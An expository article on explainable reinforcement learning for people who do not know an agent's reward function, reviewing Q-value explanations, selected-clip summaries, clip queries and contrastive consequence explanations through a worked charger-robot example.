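# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to people who do not know the reward function

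## What the reward function is, and what a user without it can see

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number after each step, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever brings a higher total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Engineers have used the method for game-playing programs, robots, self-driving cars and advice on drug treatment. The people who use these systems, or work next to them, hardly ever see the reward function. They see a machine do something they did not expect, and explainable reinforcement learning is the field of research that tries to tell them why. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

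### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot must return to its charger by one of two routes. The short route takes 4 steps, but the robot has a 10% chance of falling on each of steps 2 and 3, and a fall ends the run. The safe route takes 8 steps and has no hazards. The routes don't connect along the way, so the robot can't switch after its first step.

The robot's position at a given moment is its state, and each move open to it is an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, records one run as a sequence of states and actions. The robot's owner has not seen the reward function, which gives −1 for every step, +20 for arriving and −50 for a fall. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a similar reward function for a household robot. A robot vacuum gets a large reward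 for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs, so it may take a cautious path near a staircase.

Adding up the rewards of a run gives its total reward. On the safe route that is −8 + 20 = 12, every time. The short route can end in three ways:

| How the run ends | Probability | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on step 2 | 0.10 | 2 | −52 |
| Fall on step 3 | 0.09 | 3 | −53 |
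| Arrival | 0.81 | 4 | 16 |

Weighting each total by its probability gives −5.20 − 4.77 + 12.96 = 2.99.

The figures 2.99 and 12 are Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects, on average over many runs, if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. An agent that has learned both numbers takes the longer route.

Many agents also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the Q-value is then the average of

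r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example of discounting. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. The charger example uses no discounting (γ = 1) to keep the sums simple.

Students often confuse Q-values with rewards, according to *AI Unplugged* (2026), which describes classroom exercises on the subject. The robot's first step earns the same reward, −1, on either route, but the two Q-values for that step are nine points apart because they also include the rewards that may follow.

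Training pushes an agent towards higher total reward, so the reward function is a natural basis for describing the agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses it this way. But agents often learn behaviour that looks at odds with their reward, as Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL*.

### Why a Q-value explains so little

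Suppose the owner asks why the robot took the long, safe route, and the answer is "12 against 2.99". The owner learns only that the calculation favoured that route, which was already plain from watching. The owner can't tell from the 2.99 that the robot might fall on the short route, since a perfectly safe route of 17 steps would have almost the same Q-value, 20 − 17 = 3. The owner can't interpret the size of the gap either, because multiplying every reward by ten would change the values to 120 and 29.9 without changing the robot's behaviour.

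Researchers have given participants in experiments explanations based on Q-values. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes one that gives the average Q-value as 9.85 if the agent goes up and 9.69 if it goes down, and notes that higher is more favourable. A participant can tell from this only which direction has the higher value and by how much, on an unknown scale.

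The same problem appears in a drone example from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). If the drone goes up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end of the path. If it goes down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each along the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The undiscounted totals are equal, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. A user who sees only the two Q-values can't tell that this is the reason. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) makes the same complaint in terms of costs and benefits, arguing that comparing two Q-values shows how much the agent prefers an action but not the factors behind the preference.

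The information goes missing during learning. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps one estimate for each action in each state. After every step it compares that estimate with the reward it has just received plus its best estimate for the next state, and moves the old figure part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot's estimate for step 2 of the short route is 3.99, which is the correct value, and α is 0.1. If the robot falls, it receives a reward of −51 and there is no next state, so the estimate drops to 3.99 + 0.1 × (−51 − 3.99), or about −1.51. This number replaces the old one without recording that the robot fell. A long run of wasted steps could have produced the same number. Yau, Russell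 and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a "bottleneck on the information exposed".

The owner would get much further with the events themselves:

| | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a fall | 19% | none |
| Runs that reach the charger | 81% | all |
| Expected steps | 3.71 | 8 |

An outcome is an event that a user can recognise, such as a fall or an arrival. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses the word for both expected rewards and expected events, but only the events mean anything to someone who has never seen the reward function. Outcomes can also mislead. The average run length of 3.71 (0.10 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.81 × 4) is below 4 only because falls cut some runs short, so on its own it would make the short route look even quicker than it is.

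An owner can't learn these figures by watching the robot, because the better a policy is, the less its behaviour shows what it avoids. Once trained, the robot takes the safe route every time, so an owner who watches for a month sees many 8-step trips and no falls.

### Three meanings of "without the reward"

Papers about explaining an agent to someone without its reward function have three different situations in mind, and they don't always say which.

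Sometimes the explainer (the system that produces the explanation) has the reward function and only the user lacks it. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that crosses a grid towards a goal, past a forest, some traps and a monster. The agent works with coordinates and numerical rewards, and has no concept of a monster. The explainer simulates where a course of action leads, then translates the result into named outcomes, such as being in a trap. It uses the reward function and the agent's Q-values to do this.

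In other work, the explainer does not have the reward function either. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is unknown and builds explanations from states and actions. The explainer must then infer the agent's purpose from its behavior. For the charger robot, such an explainer would see that the robot always goes the long way, and would have to guess that the reason involves falling.

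In other cases, the reward function is available to anyone, but a layperson learns nothing from it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that it may have too many features for a person to weigh at once, or features that mean nothing to a human reader. Even people who understand every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. This difficulty arises even with simple reward functions. The charger robot's fits on one line, but an owner who memorised it would still need the two 10% risks and some arithmetic to know which route is better. Specialists have trouble with reward functions too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

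In robotics, there may soon be no written reward function to show a user, because engineers are replacing hand-written rewards with large pretrained models that judge video of the robot at work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this change through 114 methods. The models' outputs are all called "rewards", but they include success probabilities, completion percentages and preference scores, among other things. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of the models and found that their moment-to-moment scores tracked how far into a run the robot was more closely than the actual state of the task. Even the engineers who chose such a model may be unable to state exactly what it rewards.

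More than one of these situations can apply to the same method. For example, users of the grid-world explainer have not seen the reward function and could not read it anyway. But the difference matters for evidence, because if an explainer works with access to the reward function, that is only weak support for a method meant to work where nobody has it.

### What an explainer may have to work with

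An explainer may or may not have access to the reward, the agent's Q-values or its training. An earlier survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method that needs Q-values because it picks out important moments in an agent's behaviour by subtracting the lowest Q-value in a state from the highest (at the robot's fork, 12 − 2.99 = 9.01). It also describes reward decomposition, which needs access to training because a designer splits the reward into named parts before learning starts.

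| What the explainer has | What it reveals about the robot | A method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces | It takes 8 steps and arrives, every time | Any selection of clips |
| The right to query the policy | Which way it would move from any position, including ones it never reaches | The decision tree of Zhang and colleagues |
| A simulator | 19% of runs on the short route end in a fall | The forecasts of van der Waa and colleagues |
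| Q-values | 2.99 and 12 | Choosing important moments, as Milani and colleagues describe |
| The reward signal during training | How much falls, steps and arrival each add to the totals | Reward decomposition |

Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A simulator gives the 19% only if its builder modeled the risk of falling correctly, and the Q-values can be available without a simulator.

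A paper's summary does not always show which row the paper belongs in. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs access to the agent itself, although they describe their explanations as based only on observed states and actions, which suggests the top row. Its first step is to train a decision tree to imitate the agent using DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly collects new examples, including the agent's choices in states that the partly trained tree reaches. Old recordings can't supply those choices. The method of Yau and colleagues is hard to place for a different reason. It tallies the agent's expected state visits, not its rewards, but it has to build the tally while the agent is learning, so someone who receives a finished agent cannot use it.

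### The question and four kinds of answer

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the turn at the fork, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. A post-hoc explanation is for an agent that has finished training and was not designed to explain itself. Buyers usually have this kind of agent, so they cannot use any method that needs what is listed in the bottom row of the table.

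When people ask why, they usually have an alternative in mind. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, take this point from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it didn't take another route, and a good answer may be that the other route was slower. The agents in the paper follow written rules and don't learn from reward, but the point is about the person asking. In such a question, the fact is what the agent did, and the foil is the alternative the user had in mind. A contrastive explanation reports only the difference between them. For the robot's owner, the fact is the safe route and the foil is the short one. Someone who wanted the robot to stay where it was would need a different answer about the same behaviour.

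Van der Waa and colleagues let users propose a whole alternative policy as the foil, rather than a single move. Not every question is explicitly contrastive. The tool in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) lets people with no training in the field ask an agent why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it generally takes a given action. The last question calls for something closer to a global explanation.

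Researchers have developed four main kinds of explanation for people who lack the reward function. They can show the owner a short selection of recordings, known as a policy summary, and let the owner infer how the robot behaves. They can compare the expected consequences of the fact with those of the foil, here no falls in 8 steps against a 19% risk of a fall. If they had access to training, they can split the reward into parts with everyday names and show how much falls, steps and arrival each contribute to the choice. They can also have a language model write a plain account from observed behaviour, for instance that the robot keeps to the longer route whenever both routes are open.

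## Showing users selected recordings of the agent's behaviour

A video of the robot is the simplest thing to give the charger robot's owner. Anyone who can run or simulate the robot can make one without access to the reward function, because a recording contains only states and actions. The owner needs no technical vocabulary to watch it. A recording also accurately shows what the robot did, such as turning left, whatever the reason, while a written explanation may credit the robot with a motive it doesn't have.

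An agent can produce thousands of hours of traces, most of them dull, so a viewer who starts at the beginning may give up before anything important happens. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone has to choose a handful of clips, and researchers disagree about what a viewer most needs to see.

### Moments when a mistake would be costly

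Amir and Amir choose moments at which the agent's decision matters a great deal. They score each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, the same sum that gave 9.01 at the charger robot's fork:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this measure of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. To compare the fork with the rest of the trip, suppose the robot can also wait in place for one step, with the usual penalty of 1.

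| Where the robot is | Go on by the safe route | Take the short route | Wait | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 12 | 2.99 | 11 | 9.01 |
| Halfway along the safe route | 16 | not possible | 15 | 1 |
| One step from the charger | 19 | not possible | 18 | 1 |

Every state on the robot's path except the fork scores 1, so a one-clip summary will show the robot turning onto the safe route.

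The reward function determines which clip the owner sees, even though the owner never sees a Q-value. The fork stands out only because the reward function subtracts 50 for a fall. Without that penalty, the short route would be worth 12.49, the robot would take it, and the fork would score 1 like everything else. The owner can't see any of this in the clip, which just shows the robot taking the long route.

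The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation and scores each state as the agent reaches it. In the published experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including 10 states after the important one. Once the summary is full, a new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher.

Choosing clips by score alone can fill a summary with near-copies. Suppose a Pac-Man summary has room for two clips and contains a narrow escape from a ghost, scored 9, and Pac-Man eating a power pellet, scored 4. Another narrow escape, scored 8, would replace the pellet clip. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state's score with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Here it would compare the second escape with the first, reject the second because it scored lower, and keep the pellet clip.

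Amir and Amir tested both versions by asking people to choose between Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. The clips hid the score, and participants earned a bonus for picking the better agent. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the comparison of medium difficulty. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the diverse version did better than the basic one on the hardest comparison, between the two least trained agents. HIGHLIGHTS has since become a common baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) tests written summaries against it.

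The score has weaknesses, some of which Amir and Amir point out. A badly trained agent has inaccurate Q-values, so it may miss moments that a person would consider important. When many actions are available, the worst may be one that no agent would consider, in which case the gap is a poor measure of importance. The subtraction also requires a list of separate actions, which a robot arm with continuously adjustable motors doesn't have. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a measure based on statistical divergence for comparing such agents.

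### Adding a heat map

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents built on deep neural networks. They also tried to show some of the agent's reasoning, which a clip alone lacks, by overlaying the clip with a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the screen contributed to the network's output. Their method distributes the Q-value of one action backwards through the network, so that the shares in each layer add up to the original value. Each pixel's share determines its colour on the map.

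Participants compared Pac-Man agents and reflected on an agent's strategy. People who watched important moments did better on both tasks than people who watched situations that were likely to occur. The heat maps made no significant difference in most cases, although they helped participants identify some aspects of a strategy. This may be because the map divides a Q-value among pixels, so it can show that a ghost contributed to the value but not whether the agent was avoiding the ghost or hunting it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines summaries with named parts of the reward instead of heat maps.

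The choice of formula can matter as much as anything added to it. Huber and colleagues introduced a later version of the importance score that subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best. At the charger robot's fork, this gives 12 − 11 = 1 because waiting is nearly as good as setting off, so the fork no longer stands out from the rest of the trip.

### Common, rare and difficult situations

Besides high-stakes decisions, recordings can show situations that the agent meets unusually often or unusually rarely. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) identifies such situations, which requires only counting how often the agent visits each one.

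A second kind of clip shows where the agent is certain or uncertain of what to do. Sequeira and Gervasio measure this by how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the available actions:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the share of visits on which the agent took a given action, and N is the number of actions. With four directions to choose from, an agent that always goes the same way scores 0. One that splits its choices equally between two directions scores 0.5, and one that uses all four equally scores 1.

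They also pick out local minima and maxima, meaning states that the agent values no more, or no less, than any state it could reach next. A final kind of clip follows the agent along a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, so that the viewer sees it get out of trouble. Both of these need the agent's learned values. (Other researchers choose clips from which a viewer could work out the agent's objective, which is a different aim.)

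The user study recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Participants watched three agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping between floating logs, to reach a lilypad. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. The third had a badly chosen reward function. Its penalty for dying in the river was 10,000, compared with 200 for the others. That penalty, together with settings that discouraged exploration, kept it from ever reaching a lilypad. Participants believed they were watching human players, and answered questions about where each one spent its time, where it needed practice and how far it could get.

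No single selection rule gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Viewers who saw only low points or only rare situations could conclude that all the agents failed equally, and clips of only favourable moments also misled viewers. A mixture of common and rare situations worked well, which is encouraging for an explainer without the reward, since choosing those clips requires only visit counts. Viewers who saw one clip of every type were the least confident, and their answers were often far from the truth. A single long clip, from a low point to a high point, left viewers the most confident and gave them a fairly good idea of how the agents ranked.

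The agent with the excessive penalty is the most interesting case for someone who can't see the reward function. Viewers could see that it played badly, but no selection of clips helped them identify its main problem, which was jumping onto the logs. They concluded instead that it needed practice everywhere.

### Places where two agents part ways

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two competent agents. If both agents treat the same moments as critical and handle them alike, their clips will look alike, however much they differ elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) look directly for disagreements between the agents.

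Their program runs one agent and checks, at every state, which action the other would take. When the two agents' actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps (five in Frogger, ten in a driving simulator) while the program records where it goes. The program then resets the simulation to the point of disagreement, and the first agent continues. Afterwards the two agents swap roles.

This yields far too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them. Two agents with different reward functions may have Q-values on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' values for the state where each path ends, and scores the disagreement by the difference between the two sums. If both agents value the end of one path at 0.9, and value the end of the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement scores 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1.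 If one agent overtakes on the left, the other overtakes on the right, and both end up in the same place, the score is zero.

Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two Frogger agents, and those who saw clips of the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. A second study, with 45 people, was closer to the situation of a user who does not know the reward function. It used driving agents whose reward functions encouraged different traits, such as speed or distance from other cars, and participants had to say which agent showed each trait more strongly. The disagreement clips had a significant advantage in only one of the two comparisons. They seem to help people judge which agent is better, but are less reliable for working out what each agent is trying to do.

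### Scoring whole journeys

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank complete traces. They multiply the HIGHLIGHTS score of each state by a second factor and average the result over the trace. Closeness to the goal worked best of the factors they tried. They estimate it by dividing the value of the current state by the value of the final one. If the charger robot's final state is the one just before the charger, worth 19, the fork scores 9.01 × 12/19 = 5.69, and the last step still scores 1.

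Clifford and colleagues tested the new score on traces gathered throughout training, which included both good and bad runs. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, the five traces ranked highest by the ordinary score had an average reward of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. The top five by the new score had an average reward of 207 and finished in 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the difference was slight, at 68.8 steps against 70.

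Clifford and colleagues then forced the agent to take a different action at each point of the best trace and let it continue from there. In Acrobot, every detour from the new score's chosen trace took longer, whereas some detours from the old score's choice were shorter. This is a sensible check that the trace was good, but the experiments had no human viewers. The method also works least well for fully trained agents, whose users are the people most likely to need it. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent's traces are nearly all of similar quality, so ranking them reveals little. A summary that shows the agent at its best also has the fault that Sequeira and Gervasio found in clips of favourable moments.

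The rules differ in what they require of the explainer:

| What the rule looks for | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Costly decisions (Amir and Amir) | Q-values |
| Common and rare situations (Sequeira and Gervasio) | Visit counts |
| Certain and uncertain choices (Sequeira and Gervasio) | Counts of actions taken |
| Low points, high points and the paths between them (Sequeira and Gervasio) | Learned values and counts of what followed each action |
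| Disagreements (Amitai and Amir) | Both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can go back to an earlier state |
| Important journeys (Clifford and colleagues) | Q-values and the value of the final state |

Most of these rules use Q-values or state values, which training fits to the reward function, so they indirectly give the viewer information about the reward. Their success shows what is possible when the user doesn't know the reward function but the explainer has values learned from it. An explainer that has only recordings can use only the rules based on counts.

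### Letting viewers ask for clips

All these rules leave the choice of clips to a designer, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer choose. The viewer describes a kind of clip, and the system searches for it in recordings of the agent collected in advance. This requires only the ability to run the agent in a simulator, without access to its reward function or Q-values.

Searching for clips of the agent's behaviour requires a vocabulary, which a domain expert supplies as a set of true-or-false statements about a state. In the driving simulator, these include "the car is in lane 1" and "the car is behind another car". Amitai and colleagues first let people type requests freely, but some, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for. The final version of their search tool has drop-down menus for how the clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between.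 The menus for the driving simulator allow 30,000 different queries.

Suppose a viewer wants clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 2, with the car behind another vehicle throughout. The system turns the menu choices into a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-2)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on", and U means "until". Users can also use the menus to request clips in which a condition changes, such as one where a car starts behind another and later has a clear road.

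The system then builds an automaton from the formula, which is a simple machine that reads a recording one frame at a time and signals when it has found a match. Take a recording of four frames:

| Frame | Lane | Behind another car? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |

The automaton reads forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, here frame 4. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from frame 4 until it reaches a frame where such a clip could have started, here frame 3. The system returns frames 3 to 4 and continues searching from frame 5. It reads each frame at most twice, so the search time grows linearly with the length of the recording. Over ten test queries, the search took an average of 0.19 seconds, compared with 1.16 seconds to build the automaton and 0.39 seconds to make the video. Amitai and colleagues also limit the length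 of clips, because a long clip can start and end as requested but contain unrelated behaviour in the middle.

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people with no training in logic could use the queries, recruiting 40 participants and analysing the results of 38. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries to videos and to written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. They did better than chance on all six questions and were right about 90% of the time on four of them. Roughly 90% of the errors came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The test shows that laypeople can read and choose queries, but not that they understood the agent any better afterwards.

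A viewer can also ask about a situation by pointing to it instead of describing it. The explainer that Towers and colleagues presented in 2024 takes the state the user is asking about, searches past episodes for similar states, and plays a video of what the agent did next. If the robot's owner asks about the fork, the explainer plays a recording of an earlier visit to the fork and the trip to the charger that followed. The user doesn't need menus or a list of statements, but the result depends on how similarity is defined. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* later included retrieved video in its test of whether people could tell what an agent was trained to do.

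### Judging an agent by the clips one happens to see

The main objection to this approach is that viewers must interpret the clips themselves, and may do so from very little evidence, so even accurate clips can mislead them. In the Frogger comparison by Amitai and Amir, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips often marked down the best agent because it seemed "very indecisive". That impression probably came from a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. In the driving study, the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, although its reward function had nothing to do with lanes. Many viewers then answered wrongly about that agent.

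Viewers may not notice when a summary shows them too little to judge an agent. In the first Pac-Man experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on the medium-difficulty comparison, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. They suggest that summaries also show how likely each situation is. Sequeira and Gervasio similarly suggest showing overall performance figures beside the clips, because viewers extrapolate from what they see and rely on their own ideas of how a normal player behaves.

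A viewer who can search the recordings can test an interpretation before settling on it. Amitai and colleagues examined this in a second study, with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used the query system, and five had 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips available to watch. The students examined a driving agent with a planted fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. The students watched two examples, guessed what triggered the change, and then used their assigned system to check the guess. An exact answer earned 3 points.

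| | Average score of first guesses | Average score of final answer | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query system | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The final scores are close, and 13 people are too few to conclude much from them. The students' methods are more informative. Six of the eight with the query system revised their guesses, and four of those six improved them. One student ruled out a rival explanation by searching for clips with the suspected trigger, then for clips with only half of it. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of the five dropped the correct one for a broader answer that was only partly right. They couldn't search for the clips that would have shown which answer was correct. One complained, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

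Queries don't fully solve the problem. One student who had only part of the answer grew more confident in it, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The participants were also not laypeople, and finding a planted trigger is a task that suits search. Amitai and colleagues think the system may not be worth the effort for someone who wants only a general impression of an agent. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and using queries for detail.

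A more basic limit is that the system can find only what the agent has done. If the charger robot's owner searches for trips by the short route, the system returns nothing. This usefully suggests that the robot consistently avoids the route, but the owner still can't tell whether it is avoiding a danger, a slope or a patch of carpet.

### Explaining a habit

Some faults don't appear in any single clip. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so no single decision needs explaining. An explanation of the whole policy would hide the fault among everything else the service does. Rachum and colleagues propose explaining the recurring pattern itself, and found no earlier method that lets a user specify such a pattern.

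They define a behaviour as a rule that gives a policy a higher score the more strongly the policy shows a pattern, such as tailgating. To score tailgating, one would collect situations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead and average the probability that the agent does *not* slow down. If the chances of slowing in three such situations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. For a contrastive question, the score is the difference between two probabilities, such as the chance of overtaking minus the chance of staying in lane. Calculating these scores requires the agent's action probabilities in the chosen situations but not the reward.

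Someone has to choose those situations well. An agent that overtakes from 10 metres behind another car may score low on a measure based on situations where the gap is 20 metres, though anyone watching would say that it overtakes. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain such a score, for example by finding the training experiences that raised it, but they implemented none of them and ran no user study.

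Rachum and colleagues measured one behaviour during training. A simulated car first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, but later it sped up and crashed more often. They could explain the change from the reward function, because the extra speed earned more reward than the crashes took away. A user who had only the recordings and the score could tell that the car had begun to take more risks, but would have to guess why.

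## Describing expected consequences and comparing them with the user's alternative

The charger robot never takes the short route, so no recording can show its owner what would happen there. An explainer with a simulator can simulate trips along that route and report that 19% of them end in a fall, which answers the owner's question without mentioning a reward.

The owner already knows what a fall is and why it matters, so an explanation that describes falls and arrivals needs no translation. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that non-experts mostly want to know what consequences an agent's behaviour will have, and whether the agent treats them as good or bad. Some of the user questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) fit this view, such as what the robot will do next, what might go wrong and how the robot would handle it. Comparing two courses of action also keeps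 the answer short, because it can omit whatever they have in common.

An earlier method by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah lists the conditions under which an agent takes each action. For the charger robot, the list would show that the robot turns onto the long route whenever it is at the fork. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that such a list describes what an agent does but not why. Describing an action's expected consequences can give the agent's motive for choosing it.

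### From coordinates to named events

In the grid world of van der Waa and colleagues, explaining the agent's behavior in terms of traps and monsters requires two translations. The first uses a set of classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about a state, such as whether the agent is next to a wall. The second takes those answers and an action, and estimates the probability of each outcome on a fixed list: reaching the goal, landing in a trap, ending up next to the monster or entering the forest. A designer marks each outcome as positive or negative so that the explanation can present the two kinds differently.

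The classifiers can learn while the agent explores during training, but the agent never uses them. The explainer also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. If no such model is available, a separate machine learning model can learn these probabilities.

### Turning a question into a policy

A user of the grid world might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Simulating this alternative takes a complete policy, but the question covers only a few moves. Van der Waa and colleagues fill the gap by adding two sets of Q-values:

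Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned Q-values, Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user named, and Q_f gives the foil policy. The bonus must raise the value of the user's action above that of the agent's own choice. In the grid world, "right" gets the bonus until the agent reaches the wall, and then "up" does. At the charger robot's fork, the short route is worth 2.99 and the safe route 12, so the short route needs a bonus of more than 9.01. With a bonus of 10, the short route is worth 12.99, and the simulated robot takes it.

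It would be simpler to force the agent to make exactly the moves in the question. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer the bonus because the learned values still guide the agent wherever the question gives no instructions. The bonus also fades with distance from the state the user asked about, by a weight

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls. With σ at 2, the weight is 1 at the starting state, 0.37 at a distance of 2, and 0.02 at a distance of 4. Beyond that the agent is effectively back to its own policy.

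The fading can distort the comparison. If the wall is six tiles away, the bonus has almost vanished before the agent gets there, so the agent may leave the user's route early. The user then hears the consequences of a mixture of the two plans. A larger σ avoids this, but someone has to choose it to suit the question.

### An error in the printed formula

The paper trains Q_I from a reward for each action the user named. With γ for the agent's discount factor and γ_f for a separate discount factor for the bonus, the printed formula is:

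R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here a_f is the user's action, a_t is the agent's, R is the reward function and ε is a small margin. The bracket is negative whenever the user's action gives a lower immediate reward than the agent's. Suppose a step into the forest gives a reward of −3, an ordinary step gives −1, and ε is 0.1. If the user asks why the agent didn't cut through the forest, the bracket is −3 − (−1) = −2, and the "bonus" is −2.2 before any fading or discounting. This negative bonus makes the agent even less likely to try the user's route.

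Swapping the two terms in the bracket would correct the sign, but it wouldn't be enough for the charger robot. The robot's first step earns −1 on either route, so the bracket is zero in either order. The robot would then take the safe route in both simulations, leaving no difference to report. The bonus needs to make up the 9.01 gap in Q-values rather than the gap in immediate rewards. With the 10% margin, it would be 9.91, which brings the short route to 12.90.

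According to the paper, setting the discount factor γ_f to zero forces the agent to follow the user's action, but in the formula, doing so removes the bonus entirely.

These look like mistakes in writing down a sound idea, since Van der Waa and colleagues state in the accompanying text that the user's action should come out ahead. They published no simulation results that would show which formula their program used, and in their pilot survey they only asked people which example explanations they preferred.

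### What the robot's owner would hear

Once the explainer has both policies, it simulates each from the current state, translates the results into outcomes, and takes the difference between the two sets. For example, the robot's list might contain two outcomes, arriving (positive) and falling (negative).

The simplest version of the method follows only the most likely next state at each step. This fails for the robot because it has a 90% chance of staying upright on steps 2 and 3 of the short route, so the most likely run includes no fall. Both sets then contain only "arriving", and their difference is empty. The owner would learn only that both routes lead to the charger, which would make the robot's choice look foolish.

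Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the explainer could build a Markov chain instead, which keeps every possible next state along with its probability. The results now differ:

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Safe route | Arriving |
| Short route | Arriving, falling |
| Only on the safe route | None |
| On one route but not the other | Falling |

The paper offers both comparisons in the last two rows. Only the last one helps the owner, because the reason to take the safe route is to avoid a fall that could happen on the short one. An explanation modeled on the paper's templates would read: "For the next 8 steps I will follow the long route. This will bring me to the charger. On the short route I might fall."

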